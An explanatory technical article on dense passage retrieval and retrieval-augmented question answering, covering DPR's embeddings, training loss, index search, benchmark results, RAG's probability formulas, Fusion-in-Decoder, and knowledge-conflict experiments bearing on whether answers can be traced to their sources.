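# Dense passage retrieval in retrieval-augmented question answering, and its claims of trust and provenance

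## What is retrieval-augmented question answering, and why is it said to be more trustworthy?

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search component picks a few passages from a document collection, and a language model writes an answer from the question and those passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. Legal research tools and search engines that answer in prose now use it. People who recommend it usually say that its answers contain fewer falsehoods and that readers can look up where the answers came from.

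Both reasons start from a weakness of language models used alone. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. After training, it can produce many facts from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because the weights are the network's parameters. The weights contain no list of facts that a person could open and correct, and no record of which web page a fact came from.

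Language models also produce hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, they got three wrong dates. A network that has seen enough text stops misspelling words because spelling follows rules, but no rule predicts a person's birthday. If the date appeared rarely or never in the training text, the network can still produce something that looks like a date. The usual tests also reward guessing. OpenAI points out that a made-up birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

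People who study RAG often define hallucination differently from OpenAI. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) defines it as a claim that the retrieved text contradicts or fails to support. Under this definition, a model hallucinates if it gives Kalai's true birthday from its training when no retrieved passage mentions it. OpenAI's definition would not count that answer, but it would count a wrong date copied from a faulty web page, which the RAG definition would not. Readers therefore need to know which definition the researchers used to interpret a hallucination rate.

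### One question, from corpus to answer

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), the search component that Lewis and colleagues then built into their RAG models. One of the paper's example questions, "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", is easy to follow through such a system.

The document collection, or corpus, has to be prepared before the system can answer questions. Karpukhin and colleagues took the English Wikipedia as it stood on December 20, 2018, removed the tables, lists and infoboxes, and split the remaining text into blocks of 100 words, each preceded by the title of its article. This produced 21,015,324 passages. The system searches and returns these passages rather than whole articles. Fixed blocks can break off in the middle of a sentence, but in early trials they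 worked better than natural paragraphs.

In their example, the answer is in a passage about Sala Baker, an actor best known for playing "the villain Sauron" in the film trilogy. The retriever has to find that passage, or one as good, among the 21 million. Retrievers traditionally do this by matching keywords. The standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by the question words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The Baker passage contains "Lord of the Rings", but so do many others. The question's words "bad guy" could set it apart, but the passage contains "villain" instead.

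Dense retrieval compares embeddings, which are fixed-length lists of numbers (768 in DPR) that a neural network computes from text. One network computes an embedding for every passage in advance, a second computes one for the question, and the retriever returns the passages whose embeddings score highest against the question's. Training adjusts both networks until questions tend to score high with the passages that answer them. It can also give "bad guy" and "villain" similar embeddings, though they share no words. In tests by Karpukhin and colleagues, DPR beat BM25 on four of five question sets.

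The last component turns passages into an answer. Karpukhin and colleagues used a reader that copies a span of words from a passage, so it could answer "Sauron" only if that word appeared in the text. Lewis and colleagues instead used a generator, a language model that receives the question and a passage joined into one text and writes the answer word by word. A generator can phrase an answer that no passage contains verbatim, and it can draw on several passages at once. Unlike a copied span, however, a generated answer doesn't come with an exact location in the corpus, so a RAG system that prints "Sauron" with a link to the Baker passage needs a further step to produce the link.

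A person who follows that link finds a sentence that calls Sauron a villain, which is probably enough for this question. But if the top passage had described Christopher Lee as the actor who played the villain Saruman, it would have matched "bad guy" about as closely. The answer "Saruman" would then have had a real source, but that source would have supported only the claim that Saruman is a villain, not that he is the one the question asks about.

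### The two claims

Lewis and colleagues claim in their broader impact statement that a model "more strongly grounded in real factual knowledge" hallucinates less. Their evidence came largely from people who compared the model's output with that of a similar generator without retrieval. They immediately caution that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, will probably never be entirely factual.

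They also claim that people can read and edit RAG's memory because it is ordinary text, whereas some earlier systems used an external memory made of vectors. Being able to read it is described as "lending a form of interpretability to our model". To test the editing, they asked the system who held 82 leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, swapping the Wikipedia snapshot without retraining the system. With the snapshot from the matching year, it got 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders right. With the snapshot from the wrong year, it got 12% and 4% right.

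Lewis and colleagues made a modest claim about provenance, the record of which source a statement came from. They offered a store of text that people can read, along with the passages fetched for each question, but their model printed no citations. The system also finds those passages through their embeddings, which readers cannot interpret. Germany's data protection authorities write in the guidance of their joint conference, the DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), that nobody can trace why a passage receives the embedding it does or what exactly the embedding means.

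In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) examine that closed part. They credit Lewis and colleagues with the argument that retrieval is more trustworthy because the source document "has provenance and can be examined", but add that how well this works depends on what the embedding retains from the document. Their example is a biography of Mary Somerville that mentions her work in astronomy and mathematics, her gender, her Scottish origin and her part in the movement for women's suffrage. Each of these details matters to a different question, but the embedding has the same length whatever the passage contains, and some details are easier to recover from it than others. A search for a question about suffrage could therefore miss the biography even though it plainly states the answer.

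Both claims are still current. The British government's *AI Insights* guidance, updated in December 2025, counts the reduction of hallucinations among the most significant advantages of RAG. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) agrees, and adds that users can trace generated content back to specific source documents. This claim about tracing goes well beyond what Lewis and colleagues claimed in 2020. Tracing a sentence to a passage requires a link between the two, which retrieval alone doesn't create.

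Other recent authors make more cautious claims about provenance than about hallucination. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagen, Mothe and colleagues report on a September 2025 seminar of 39 researchers. They call RAG a proven way to ground a model's statements and so combat hallucination, but they list provenance tracking and the role citations should play as open research questions. The DSK is stricter, holding that when a system documents its sources, people can see what went into the language model but not how the output arises from that input.

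"Where the answer came from" can mean two things. A passage supports a statement when the passage, read on its own, shows the statement to be true. A citation is faithful when the model relied on the passage it names. Suppose a model produces "Sauron" from its parametric knowledge, and the software then finds the passage about Baker, which agrees, and cites it. The passage supports the answer, but the citation isn't faithful. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know who the villain is, but it matters a good deal to someone trying to find out why a system gave bad medical advice, because the cited page may have had no part in it.

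### What has to go right

Five conditions must hold for an answer to be both correct and traceable in the way advocates of retrieval-augmented question answering describe. The following sections test them.

1. The corpus holds a correct passage. A Wikipedia snapshot from 2018 can't contain the events of 2019, and a fact that stood only in an infobox disappeared when Karpukhin and colleagues stripped the infoboxes out. The DSK makes the quality, currency and completeness of the documents the first thing an operator should check, and wants the check repeated regularly.

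2. The retriever finds it. In the example this means getting from "bad guy" to "villain" among 21 million candidates. Whatever an embedding has lost or buried does its damage here. So can a bad fit between the embedding model and the corpus: the DSK warns against searching German documents with a model that never trained on German.

3. The generator uses it. Language models sometimes make unsupported claims even with the relevant evidence in the prompt, as *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* notes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that can search repeatedly, gives some of the occasions: the passages are on the right topic but lack the needed fact, or they conflict with each other, or the evidence sits in the middle of a long prompt. The DSK describes the ideal as a model that contributes only the language while the documents contribute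 all the facts, and concedes that current systems don't always reach it.

4. The citation names it. The system has fetched several passages, perhaps dozens, and the link has to point to the one that supports the statement. For a full account of where the answer came from, it also has to be the one that the model relied on.

5. A reader can and does check it. "Can" already asks for something: a link to a 300-page PDF, or to a file behind a login, gives a reader little to work with. "Does" is a matter of habit. One working group in the seminar that Hagen and colleagues describe worried about cognitive offloading, where people leave the thinking to the system.

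The claim about hallucination depends mostly on the corpus, the retriever and the generator, while the claim about provenance also depends on the citation and the reader. As a hypothetical example, if each of the five conditions held for 90% of questions, independently of the others, all five would hold for about 59%. Real failures surely aren't independent, since an obscure question makes several parts of the system more likely to fail at once. An answer can also be correct when one part fails. If the retriever finds nothing useful, the generator may still produce "Sauron" from its weights, giving the user a correct answer with no source or an irrelevant one.

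Checking also catches some failures much better than others. A reader can easily see that a cited passage never mentions the answer, but will recognize a wrong fact in a passage only if they already know better. A reader also cannot tell when the retriever ranked a better passage too low to fetch, because the list of sources shows only what was fetched.

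## How does dense passage retrieval choose which passages to read?

If a passage ranks too low, neither the language model nor the user gets it, so both claims about RAG depend on how the ranking works. DPR ranks passages with a single arithmetic operation on two vectors. Nearly all the work Karpukhin and colleagues describe goes into producing vectors for which this operation gives good results.

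### From text to a score

DPR's vectors come from BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Google trained BERT to fill in missing words using the words on both sides, and other developers then adapted it to their own tasks. DPR contains two copies of BERT, one for questions and one for passages, which start out identical but become different during training.

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes 768 numbers for each token. Nobody decides what any single number stands for. The numbers depend on the surrounding text, so "ring" gets different numbers in a passage about Tolkien than in one about boxing. Every text begins with a marker token, and DPR keeps only that token's 768 numbers. So 768 numbers represent the 100 words about Sala Baker together with their article title, and another 768 represent the question "Who is the bad guy in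 lord of the rings?".

DPR scores a passage by taking the dot product of the question's vector and the passage's vector, which means multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. Suppose the vectors had three numbers instead of 768, and the question's vector were (2, 0, 1). If the Baker passage had the vector (1, 3, 2), it would score 2×1 + 0×3 + 1×2 = 4. Two other passages with the vectors (0, 5, 2) and (1, 4, −1) would score 2 and 1, so the Baker passage would rank first. The passages' middle numbers make no difference here because the question has a zero in that position, but they could decide the ranking for another question.

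Karpukhin and colleagues also tried other ways to compare vectors. Ranking by straight-line distance did about as well as the dot product. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, did worse.

### Why the passage vector cannot depend on the question

A network can compare a question and a passage much more closely if it receives them as one text. The numbers it computes for "villain" in the passage then depend on "bad guy" in the question. DPR's reader, the part that copies out the answer, processes the question together with each passage the retriever has fetched, up to 100 in total.

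It would be far too slow for the whole corpus. Computing the vectors for 21 million passages took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors. A joint network of the same size would need at least about that long for every question, because none of its work could start before the question arrived. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore require a score that is "decomposable", meaning that it splits into a part computed from the question alone and a part computed from the passage alone:

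$$\text{score}(q, p) = E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(p)$$

Here $E_Q$ is the question encoder and $E_P$ is the passage encoder. The passage vectors are already stored, so $E_Q$ is the only encoder the system has to run when a question comes in.

Because $E_P$ computes a passage's 768 numbers before any question is asked, the same vector has to serve every question about that passage. The question affects how much weight each number gets, but the system doesn't reread the text when it ranks passages. If the vector doesn't capture a detail, no wording of the question can make the passage rank higher because of that detail.

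DPR scores each passage independently, so it cannot detect when the top twenty passages all repeat one fact or when two of them contradict each other. The stored vectors work only with the encoders that produced them. An operator can add a new article by encoding only that article, but after retraining the passage encoder, the operator must encode all 21 million passages again.

### Searching 21 million vectors

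The simplest search computes every dot product and sorts the results. For DPR's corpus, this takes about 16 billion multiplications per question. The vectors fill about 65 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

DPR uses FAISS, an open-source library from Facebook's AI laboratory, to avoid most of this work. Its two main tools are compressing the vectors and searching only some of them (Douze, 2024, *The Faiss library*). FAISS can limit the search by sorting the vectors into clusters in advance. It then compares the query with the center of each cluster and scans only the clusters whose centers are closest (*NLP-Powered Repository and Search Engine for Academic Papers*, 2024).

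Karpukhin and colleagues used a graph instead. Their index links each passage vector to as many as 512 similar vectors, and a search follows the links to closer matches until it finds none closer. On one server with 512 gigabytes of memory, this returned the top 100 passages for 995 questions per second. BM25 handled 23.7 questions per second on each processor thread, but it read its index from files rather than from memory, so the speeds aren't directly comparable. BM25's index took about half an hour to build, while the graph took 8.5 hours on top of the 8.8 hours for the vectors.

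These shortcuts make the search approximate. An index that divides up the space of vectors can miss some results, as *Online Search Tool for Graphical Patterns in Electronic Band Structures* (2017) notes about a search engine for materials scientists that uses the same kind of method. The passage with the highest score in the corpus can therefore fail to reach the language model if the search skips its part of the index. Approximate methods often perform about as well as an exact search, so this is probably a smaller problem than a bad vector.

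### What the training rewards

Each training example consists of a question, a positive passage, which should rank high, and some negative passages, which should rank low. If the positive passage scores $s^+$ and the negatives score $s_1$ to $s_n$, the loss for that question is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the positive passage. In the toy example, the positive passage is the Baker passage, which scores 4, and the other two score 2 and 1. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6, $e^2$ about 7.4 and $e^1$ about 2.7, the probability is 54.6 / 64.7, or about 0.84, and the loss is about 0.17. If the passage that scores 2 rose to 4, level with the Baker passage, the probability would fall to 0.49 and the loss would rise to 0.72. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights of both encoders to lower the loss.

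Training lowers a negative passage's score more when that passage has a larger share of the total. The passage that scores 2 has a share of 0.11, and the one that scores 1 has a share of 0.04. A passage that scored −5 would have a share of about 0.0001, so the encoders would learn almost nothing from it. Most of the 21 million passages are like this for any given question, so the choice of negatives matters a lot.

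DPR gets most of its negatives with little extra computation by reusing passages already in the training batch. Each batch contains 128 questions, each with its own positive passage. For each question, the positives of the other 127 serve as negatives, called in-batch negatives. Encoding 128 questions and 128 passages thus yields 16,384 scores, of which 128 should be high and the rest low. With seven negatives per question, taking them from the same batch instead of from the whole training set raised top-5 accuracy on development questions from 42.6% to 51.1%. With 127 in-batch negatives, accuracy reached 55.8%.

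But the other passages in a batch are usually about unrelated subjects. The encoders can tell the Baker passage from one about photosynthesis by broad topic alone. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore added one harder negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranks high but that doesn't contain the answer. For the Lord of the Rings question, this could be a passage about the films' music. Every question in the batch uses all of these extra passages, so each has 255 negatives. Top-5 accuracy rose by another ten points, to 65.8%. Adding a second BM25 negative per question didn't improve it further.

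Training rewards vectors that separate an answer passage from passages on other topics and from a few that share its keywords. It doesn't directly reward keeping details that aren't needed to answer any training question, and its objective has no term for whether a passage is true or comes from a reliable source.

The training labels only approximate whether a passage answers the question. Three of the five question sets had questions and answers but no suitable passages, so Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest BM25 result that contained the answer string as the positive, without checking that it supported the answer. If none of the top 100 results contained the string, they dropped the question. In TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, this left 60,413 of 78,785 training questions, removing the nearly one quarter on which keyword search had failed. A passage that gives the right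 answer in different words counts as a negative, so training lowers its score.

On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers marked by annotators in Wikipedia, using BM25's picks as positives instead of the annotators' passages lowered top-20 accuracy by only one point, from 78.1% to 77.1%. This is only partly reassuring. The accuracy measure also checks only for the answer string, so it was unlikely to detect a retriever that had learned to fetch passages with the right string but the wrong content.

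The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores in the example would leave it at 0.17. Training therefore gives no fixed meaning to a score of 4 or 14. This matters for trust because DPR returns its 20 highest-scoring passages even when the corpus can't answer the question, and the scores are a poor guide to whether it can.

### The results in 2020

Karpukhin and colleagues measured retrieval by top-k accuracy and final answers by exact match, the share of questions where the reader's answer matches a reference answer, ignoring small differences in formatting. In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran the released encoders with their own search software. They got nearly the same figures for DPR but clearly better ones for BM25. The table shows both BM25 results beside those of DPR trained separately on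 each question set.

| Question set | BM25 top-20, original | BM25 top-20, replication | DPR top-20 | Exact match with BM25 | Exact match with DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1% | 62.9% | 78.4% | 32.6% | 41.5% |
| TriviaQA | 66.9% | 76.4% | 79.4% | 52.4% | 56.8% |
| WebQuestions | 55.0% | 62.4% | 73.2% | 29.9% | 34.6% |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9% | 80.7% | 79.8% | 24.9% | 25.9% |
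| SQuAD | 68.8% | 71.1% | 63.2% | 38.1% | 29.8% |

With the better BM25, DPR's advantage of nearly 20 points on Natural Questions shrinks slightly but remains large. On TriviaQA it shrinks from 12.5 points to 3. On CuratedTREC it disappears, although in the replication a version of DPR trained on four question sets together reached 88.8%. Ma and colleagues couldn't find the cause of the discrepancy in the BM25 results because the code for the original runs wasn't public. They also found that combining the DPR and BM25 rankings beats DPR alone, contrary to most of the original results.

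DPR did worse than BM25 on SQuAD in both studies. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The people who wrote SQuAD's questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words, which suits a keyword formula like BM25. The passages also come from only about 500 Wikipedia articles, which makes the training examples very lopsided. If the first reason is right, BM25's score on SQuAD is a poor guide to its performance in real searches, where people don't have the passage yet. But some people know the exact words they want to find, such as a lawyer looking for a clause or a doctor looking for a drug name.

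In one such example from the paper, the question is "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?" BM25 returned a passage that names the actor, Paul Kaye, but DPR returned a biography of Pål Sverre Hagen, a Norwegian actor who played the explorer Thor Heyerdahl. The vector seems to have captured an actor and something like "Thor", but not the rare name. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that DPR may lack the capacity to represent rare phrases. DPR did better on "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?", finding a passage on the Irish Sea, while BM25 returned one on British cycling that repeats "England" and "Ireland".

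The two methods rarely fetch the same text. Ma and colleagues compared the top 20 passages from each on Natural Questions and found that only about 6% of the combined passages appeared in both lists. Two systems with different retrievers could give a user the same answer with almost entirely different sources.

DPR outperformed BM25 on the development questions of Natural Questions after training on only 1,000 example questions, and it kept improving up to the full 59,000. Its ability to match "body of water" with "sea" evidently comes mostly from BERT's original training. DPR also worked on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. After training only on Natural Questions, it scored 69.9% on WebQuestions, about five points below the best version of DPR and well above either BM25 result.

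All of these retrieval figures are based on string matching. Top-20 accuracy of 78.4% means that for 78.4% of the questions, at least one of the 20 retrieved passages contained an accepted answer. A passage about a heavy metal band named after Sauron would count as a success for the Lord of the Rings question, though it would be useless as a source. Such false matches are more likely when the answer is a year or a common name, and when the system fetches 100 passages rather than 20. The measure can also miss useful passages, such as one that calls the villain only "the Dark Lord". DPR could have found real support for more or fewer than 78.4% of the questions, but I expect it was fewer.

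There is also a large gap between retrieval accuracy and final answer accuracy. The reader did best on Natural Questions with 50 passages. Those passages contained the answer string for roughly 80% of the questions, but the reader produced it for only 41.5%. In some of the other cases, the string appeared in a passage that didn't answer the question. In others, the reader picked the wrong words or gave a correct answer that differed from the reference. Exact match doesn't distinguish between these cases.

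Researchers still use top-k accuracy. *Rankify* (2025), a software toolkit for comparing retrievers, reports it for DPR and its successors. In *Rankify*'s test on Natural Questions, DPR's top passage contained the answer string 48.67% of the time, so a system that showed users only that passage would leave out the answer slightly more than half the time.

### What the models of 2025 and 2026 keep and change

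DPR itself is now mainly a reference point, but its basic method is still used. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that, like DPR, turns each text into one vector, with 768 numbers by default. Its final training stage still raises the score of a matching pair relative to in-batch and hard negatives. Google's larger Gemini Embedding 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding use versions of the same loss. Passages are still encoded before the question is asked.

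Newer retrievers replace BERT with models built to generate text, which were trained on far more of it. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from language models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 billion in each of DPR's encoders. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from Gemini so that the embedding model can build on what Gemini learned in training. Some newer models are still small enough to run on a phone, such as EmbeddingGemma 2, which needs only 271 million parameters for text.

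These models use one network for both questions and passages. A short instruction before the question specifies the kind of match needed, such as a search result or a fact check. In Qwen3 Embedding, the instruction changes only the question's vector, so an operator can use the same stored passage vectors for several tasks. However, the instruction still can't recover information that a passage's vector lacks.

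All three models also train with cosine similarity, which did worse in DPR's tests, but they divide it by a small number called the temperature before computing the loss. Cosine similarity ranges only from −1 to 1. Without the division, a positive passage at 1 and 255 negatives at −1 would give the positive a probability of about 3%, so even perfect vectors would have a high loss. Dividing by the temperature widens the range, so the positive's probability can get close to 1.

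Input lengths have grown much more than vector sizes. DPR's passages had 100 words. EmbeddingGemma 2 trained on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, and Qwen3 Embedding accepts about 32,000 tokens. Gemini Embedding 2's vectors have 3,072 numbers, and the largest Qwen3 model's have 4,096. At its full training length, EmbeddingGemma 2 puts about sixty times as much text as DPR into a vector of the same size. Operators can still split documents, and many short passages will fit a question more precisely than one long one, but long inputs make it tempting to skip this step.

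Developers now choose negatives more carefully too. They often find hard ones with an embedding model instead of BM25, which yields passages that resemble the answer in meaning as well as wording. Some of these are correct answers that nobody had labeled. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), on models that search images of document pages, keeps a candidate only if its score is below 95% of the positive's score. Zhang and colleagues leave a passage out of the loss if it scores more than 0.1 above the positive. Both rules use a model's scores to judge which negatives are mislabeled, so they can also discard wrong passages that the model scores too high, which are the most useful kind for training.

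In-batch negatives cause a different problem now that one model has to handle many tasks. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) notes that they work very well for retrieval but can give the wrong training signal for classification, where two texts in a batch may belong to the same class and shouldn't be pushed apart.

Small models now also learn from larger ones. EmbeddingGemma 2 spent most of its training learning to copy the vectors that Gemini Embedding 2 produces. Schechter Vera and colleagues found that more copying eventually stopped helping. On a benchmark of images, videos and documents, an intermediate version stayed at about 52.3 points with extra copying but rose to 55.5 when trained against negatives, as DPR is.

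The newest releases combine these methods and extend them to images. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) reports a family of models with up to 9 billion parameters, trained on 51 million query-target pairs, with publicly available data and code. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports the best results on RTEB, a retrieval benchmark, as of November 30, 2026. Adding support for document images to Nemotron did not change its text vectors, so operators do not have to encode their whole corpus again.

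The training data has changed the most. DPR learned from at most tens of thousands of questions per dataset, nearly all written by people. Zhang and colleagues used a language model with 32 billion parameters to write about 150 million training pairs. For the retrieval pairs, the model was given a document and a description of a person who might search for it, then wrote a query of a specified type, length, difficulty and language. This method covers languages and subjects with hardly any human-written questions, and the resulting models did very well on benchmarks.

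It also repeats SQuAD's unusual setup, in which the writer of each question can see the passage. The invented searchers and varied query types probably reduce the copying of words, but the questions still depend on what the language model picks out of the document. For the second stage of training, Zhang and colleagues kept about 12 million of the synthetic pairs, those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. That filter removes many bad pairs, but it may also remove good ones in which the question and the passage use different words, like "bad guy" and "villain" in the 2020 example.

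## How does the language model use the passages, and does it depend on them?

The language model can draw on both the retrieved passages and its own weights. If it would have written the same answer without the passages, their quality is weak evidence of the answer's quality, and a link to them doesn't show where the answer came from. How easily anyone can check this depends on how the system combines the passages with the question. The first RAG model combined them in a way that allowed a partial check, but most later systems don't.

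### The passage as a hidden variable

Lewis and colleagues trained their model on questions and answers, without labels showing which passage each answer should come from. They therefore treated the passage as a hidden variable, which affects the answer but isn't observed. The model bases a possible answer on each retrieved passage and averages the results, giving more weight to passages that the retriever scores higher.

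This takes two probabilities. The retriever turns DPR's scores into probabilities with the same exponentials as in DPR's training loss. The generator, a Facebook language model called BART with about 400 million weights, reads the question with one passage at a time and assigns a probability to the answer. For a question $x$, a passage $z$ and an answer $y$ made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_N$, the version called RAG-Sequence computes

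$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

The product is the probability that the generator writes the whole answer given passage $z$, where each token also depends on the tokens before it. The sum covers only the top $k$ passages, 5 or 10 in training, so the result is an approximation.

Suppose the retriever fetches two passages for the Lord of the Rings question, one about Sala Baker with a probability of 0.7 and one about the films' music with a probability of 0.3. The generator gives "Sauron" a probability of 0.8 with the Baker passage and 0.1 with the music passage. The total probability of "Sauron" is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The Baker passage contributes 0.56 of this, or about 95%. Statisticians call that share the passage's posterior probability, which is its original 0.7 updated once the answer is known.

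The share doesn't show whether the generator needed any passage at all, which limits its use as a citation. Suppose the generator learned enough about the films in training to give "Sauron" a probability of 0.8 with either passage. The total is then 0.8, and the Baker passage's share falls back to 0.7, the probability the retriever gave it. The share measures how much better one retrieved passage predicts the answer than the others do, but the sum has no term for answering without a passage. Lewis and colleagues tried adding such a term and left it out because it didn't improve the results.

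Their second version, RAG-Token, moves the sum inside the product:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

RAG-Token lets each token draw on a different passage. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and two passages each have a retrieval probability of 0.5. The first passage gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. RAG-Sequence gives the whole answer a probability of 0.09, because neither passage makes both tokens likely. RAG-Token gives each token 0.5, so the answer gets 0.25. On Natural Questions, where answers are short, the two versions scored almost the same, with 44.5% exact match for RAG-Sequence and 44.1% for RAG-Token.

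Training raises the probability of the correct answer by adjusting the generator and the question encoder together. If one passage makes the correct answer more likely than the others do, the question's vector shifts to give that passage a higher score. The passage encoder and the index stay fixed, because changing them would mean encoding the corpus repeatedly. Training the question encoder raised RAG-Sequence's score on development questions from Natural Questions from 41.2% to 44.0%. But this training can only make better use of the passage vectors that DPR has already computed.

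This objective does not force the generator to use the passages. In early trials on story writing, the retriever came to fetch the same documents regardless of the prompt, and the generator learned to ignore them. The system then did no better than BART alone. Lewis and colleagues suspect that writing stories requires less factual knowledge than answering questions.

### Reading many passages at once

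The next step was to let the generator see all the passages together. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, introduced Fusion-in-Decoder, a generator in two parts. An encoder processes each passage separately, joined to the question and the passage's title. A decoder then writes the answer while drawing on the encoder's output for every passage. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) puts this into one line:

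$$a = D([E(\tilde{p}_1); \dots; E(\tilde{p}_n)])$$

Here $\tilde{p}_i$ is a passage with the question and title attached, $E$ is the encoder, $D$ is the decoder, and the semicolons mean concatenation. The order of the passages doesn't affect the answer.

Because the encoder never compares one passage with another, its computation grows only linearly with the number of passages, so Izacard and Grave could use 100 per question. Going from 10 to 100 passages added 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA. The larger model reached 51.4% on Natural Questions. Model size doesn't explain the gain over RAG, because the smaller model, with 220 million weights against BART's 400 million, reached 48.2% and beat both RAG versions.

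The formula doesn't compute a separate answer probability for each passage, so we can no longer calculate a passage's share of the answer's probability, like the 95% in the toy example. The decoder's attention weights set how strongly it draws on each token at each step, but they aren't shares of that probability.

Most systems now use an even simpler method and paste the passages into the prompt of a general-purpose model. In *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark for RAG with damaged documents, a dense search picks the top five chunks of text and the software puts them before the question. The models include Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. Such a model processes the passages, question and instructions as one text, so again there is no direct way to see how much the passages contributed to the answer. To find out whether an answer depended on a passage, someone has to change or remove the passage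 and see whether the answer changes.

### Evidence from changing and removing passages

Lewis and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind by swapping Wikipedia snapshots. With the wrong snapshot, the share of world leaders that the system named correctly fell from about 70% to 12% or less. A model answering from its weights would have given the same names with either snapshot, so the answers to these questions followed the passages. The system correctly named 12% of 2016 leaders using the 2018 snapshot and 4% of 2018 leaders using the 2016 snapshot, perhaps because articles often mention the previous holder of an office but rarely the next one.

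It's a favorable test, though. Wikipedia states plainly who holds an office, and the weights of a model of BART's size probably stored little about many of these people that could conflict with the text.

Other results from the same paper show that RAG also uses knowledge stored in its weights. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, RAG still got 11.8% right. A reader that copies its answer from a passage would have scored zero. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage of generating answers, and it does improve accuracy. The passages may have helped with some of these answers, since a text that mentions only "the Dark Lord" could help a generator write "Sauron". But a user who checks the passages won't find the answer in any of them. When DPR retrieves 50 passages, none contains the answer string for roughly a fifth of Natural Questions.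 If RAG's retriever missed about as many, answers that appear in none of the passages would make up around one in twenty of its correct answers.

The passage shares show a similar pattern within a single sentence. Lewis and colleagues had RAG-Token write a quiz clue whose answer was Hemingway, and they computed the share of each of five passages for every token. The passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* had a high share at the start of that title, as did the one that mentions *A Farewell to Arms* at the start of the second title. After the first word of each title, the shares flattened out, as happens when every passage predicts the next word about equally well. To check whether the titles were in the weights, they gave BART the clue's opening up to "The Sun", without any passages, and it completed the title. It did the same with the second book. So the passages seem to have determined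 which books the clue would name, and the weights could supply the rest of the titles. This is only one example, but it suggests that a sentence may have no single source, even when a system tracks sources word by word.

In Izacard and Grave's comparison, T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, answered 36.6% of Natural Questions correctly without any passages. When a model can answer a question alone, a correct answer next to a correct passage is weak evidence that the passage made any difference.

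### Conflicts in the models of 2021

It is easiest to tell whether an answer came from the passage or the model's weights when the two disagree. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such disagreements by swapping names in the passages. One question was whom the United States fought in the First World War. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage, so that it said the United States declared war on Taiwan, but the model still answered "Germany".

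They used T5 models trained on Natural Questions, with one DPR passage per question, and tested only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. If $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the substitute, their memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the model never gives the memorized answer instead of the one in the passage. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in training. So when the model fell back on memory, it mostly gave answers it had learned while being trained for the task. Both figures leave out a common third outcome, in which the altered passage led the model to an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute.

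Some of this may come from oddities in the altered passages rather than from the models' tendency to keep their original answers. People who read a sample of the altered passages identified the substitute answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original answers in unaltered passages. With the oddest passages, where a word or name replaced a number or date, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. Longpre and colleagues note that this could give some accidental protection against crude misinformation.

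The ratio rose with model size, from below 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion, on questions whose answers the model had seen in training. It also rose when the retriever used in training was worse. If the training passages often lack the answer, the generator can lower its loss only by answering from its weights. It then does the same when passages do contain the answer, so a weak retriever can hurt performance even on questions where it finds the right text.

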